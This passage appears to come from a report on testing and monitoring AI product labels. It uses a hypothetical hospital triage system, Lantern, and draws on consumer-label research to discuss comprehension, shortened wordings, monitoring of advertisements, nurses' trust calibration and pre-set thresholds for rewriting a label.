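People who say they would buy a product may not do so. BETA warns that its experiment showed people unbranded devices with little other information, so the labels stood out more than they would in a shop. It also cites research suggesting that people overstate what they would pay by about 21% in such experiments. Chiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which the US government's trust mark affected final purchases only among people who already knew something about cybersecurity.

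Experiments in which choices have real consequences help show whether readers understand a level. Cranor and colleagues ran one that gave participants a financial reason to choose as they really would, and people still paid more for devices with good security and privacy. A hospital group could go further by randomly giving each of its purchasing committees one of two accurate wordings for a real product, then comparing the questions they asked the supplier, such as whether anyone had tested how the product ranks patients.

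A larger problem is that many people see only a headline or an advertisement, not the label itself. In the coverage of Astra, "critical capability" easily became "critical risk". Suppose 75% of people who read Lantern's label understand its scope, but only 40% of those who see just the seller's advertisement do. If one in ten people reads the label and the other nine see only the advertisement, 43.5% understand the scope overall (0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 40).

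Before release, the designer can ask a few journalists and salespeople to shorten the label, then test whether new readers understand the shortened versions. A wording that readers still understand when it is shortened may be a better choice than one that scores higher at full length.

### What to monitor after release

BETA expects people to understand labels better as they get used to them, especially with a public education campaign. That is plausible for shields on light bulbs, which shoppers might see every month, but less plausible for labels on triage systems, which a hospital may buy once in ten years. The designer can check whether understanding improves by asking new readers the same questions each year, since answers to different questions wouldn't be comparable.

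Advertisements and news reports are easy to monitor by collecting 100 mentions of the level every few months and counting how many include the audit's scope and finding. The auditor can also record buyers' questions, and the seller can count how many people open the detailed report. If many buyers ask whether the audit covered patient safety, the label does not make the scope clear enough.

The hospital needs a different measure for nurses' behavior. It can compare how often nurses override Lantern when it is right and when it is wrong, before and after they see the label. If they override it less often in both cases, the label has raised their trust without calibrating it.

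Someone also has to check that the label is still true, because a false label misleads even readers who understand it. In 2010, American government investigators obtained Energy Star certification, a mark for energy efficiency, for fake products, including a gas-powered alarm clock. Finland reviews labeled devices every two years, and Germany can test one at any time. Cranor and colleagues recommend a central register that software can read, so that outsiders can check a device's behavior against its label.

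The designer should decide before release which results would lead to a rewrite. For Lantern, the seller might have to change the wording if more than 20% of buyers think the audit covered the ranking of patients. Without a rule like this, a seller who benefits from the mistake can always ask for another year of data.
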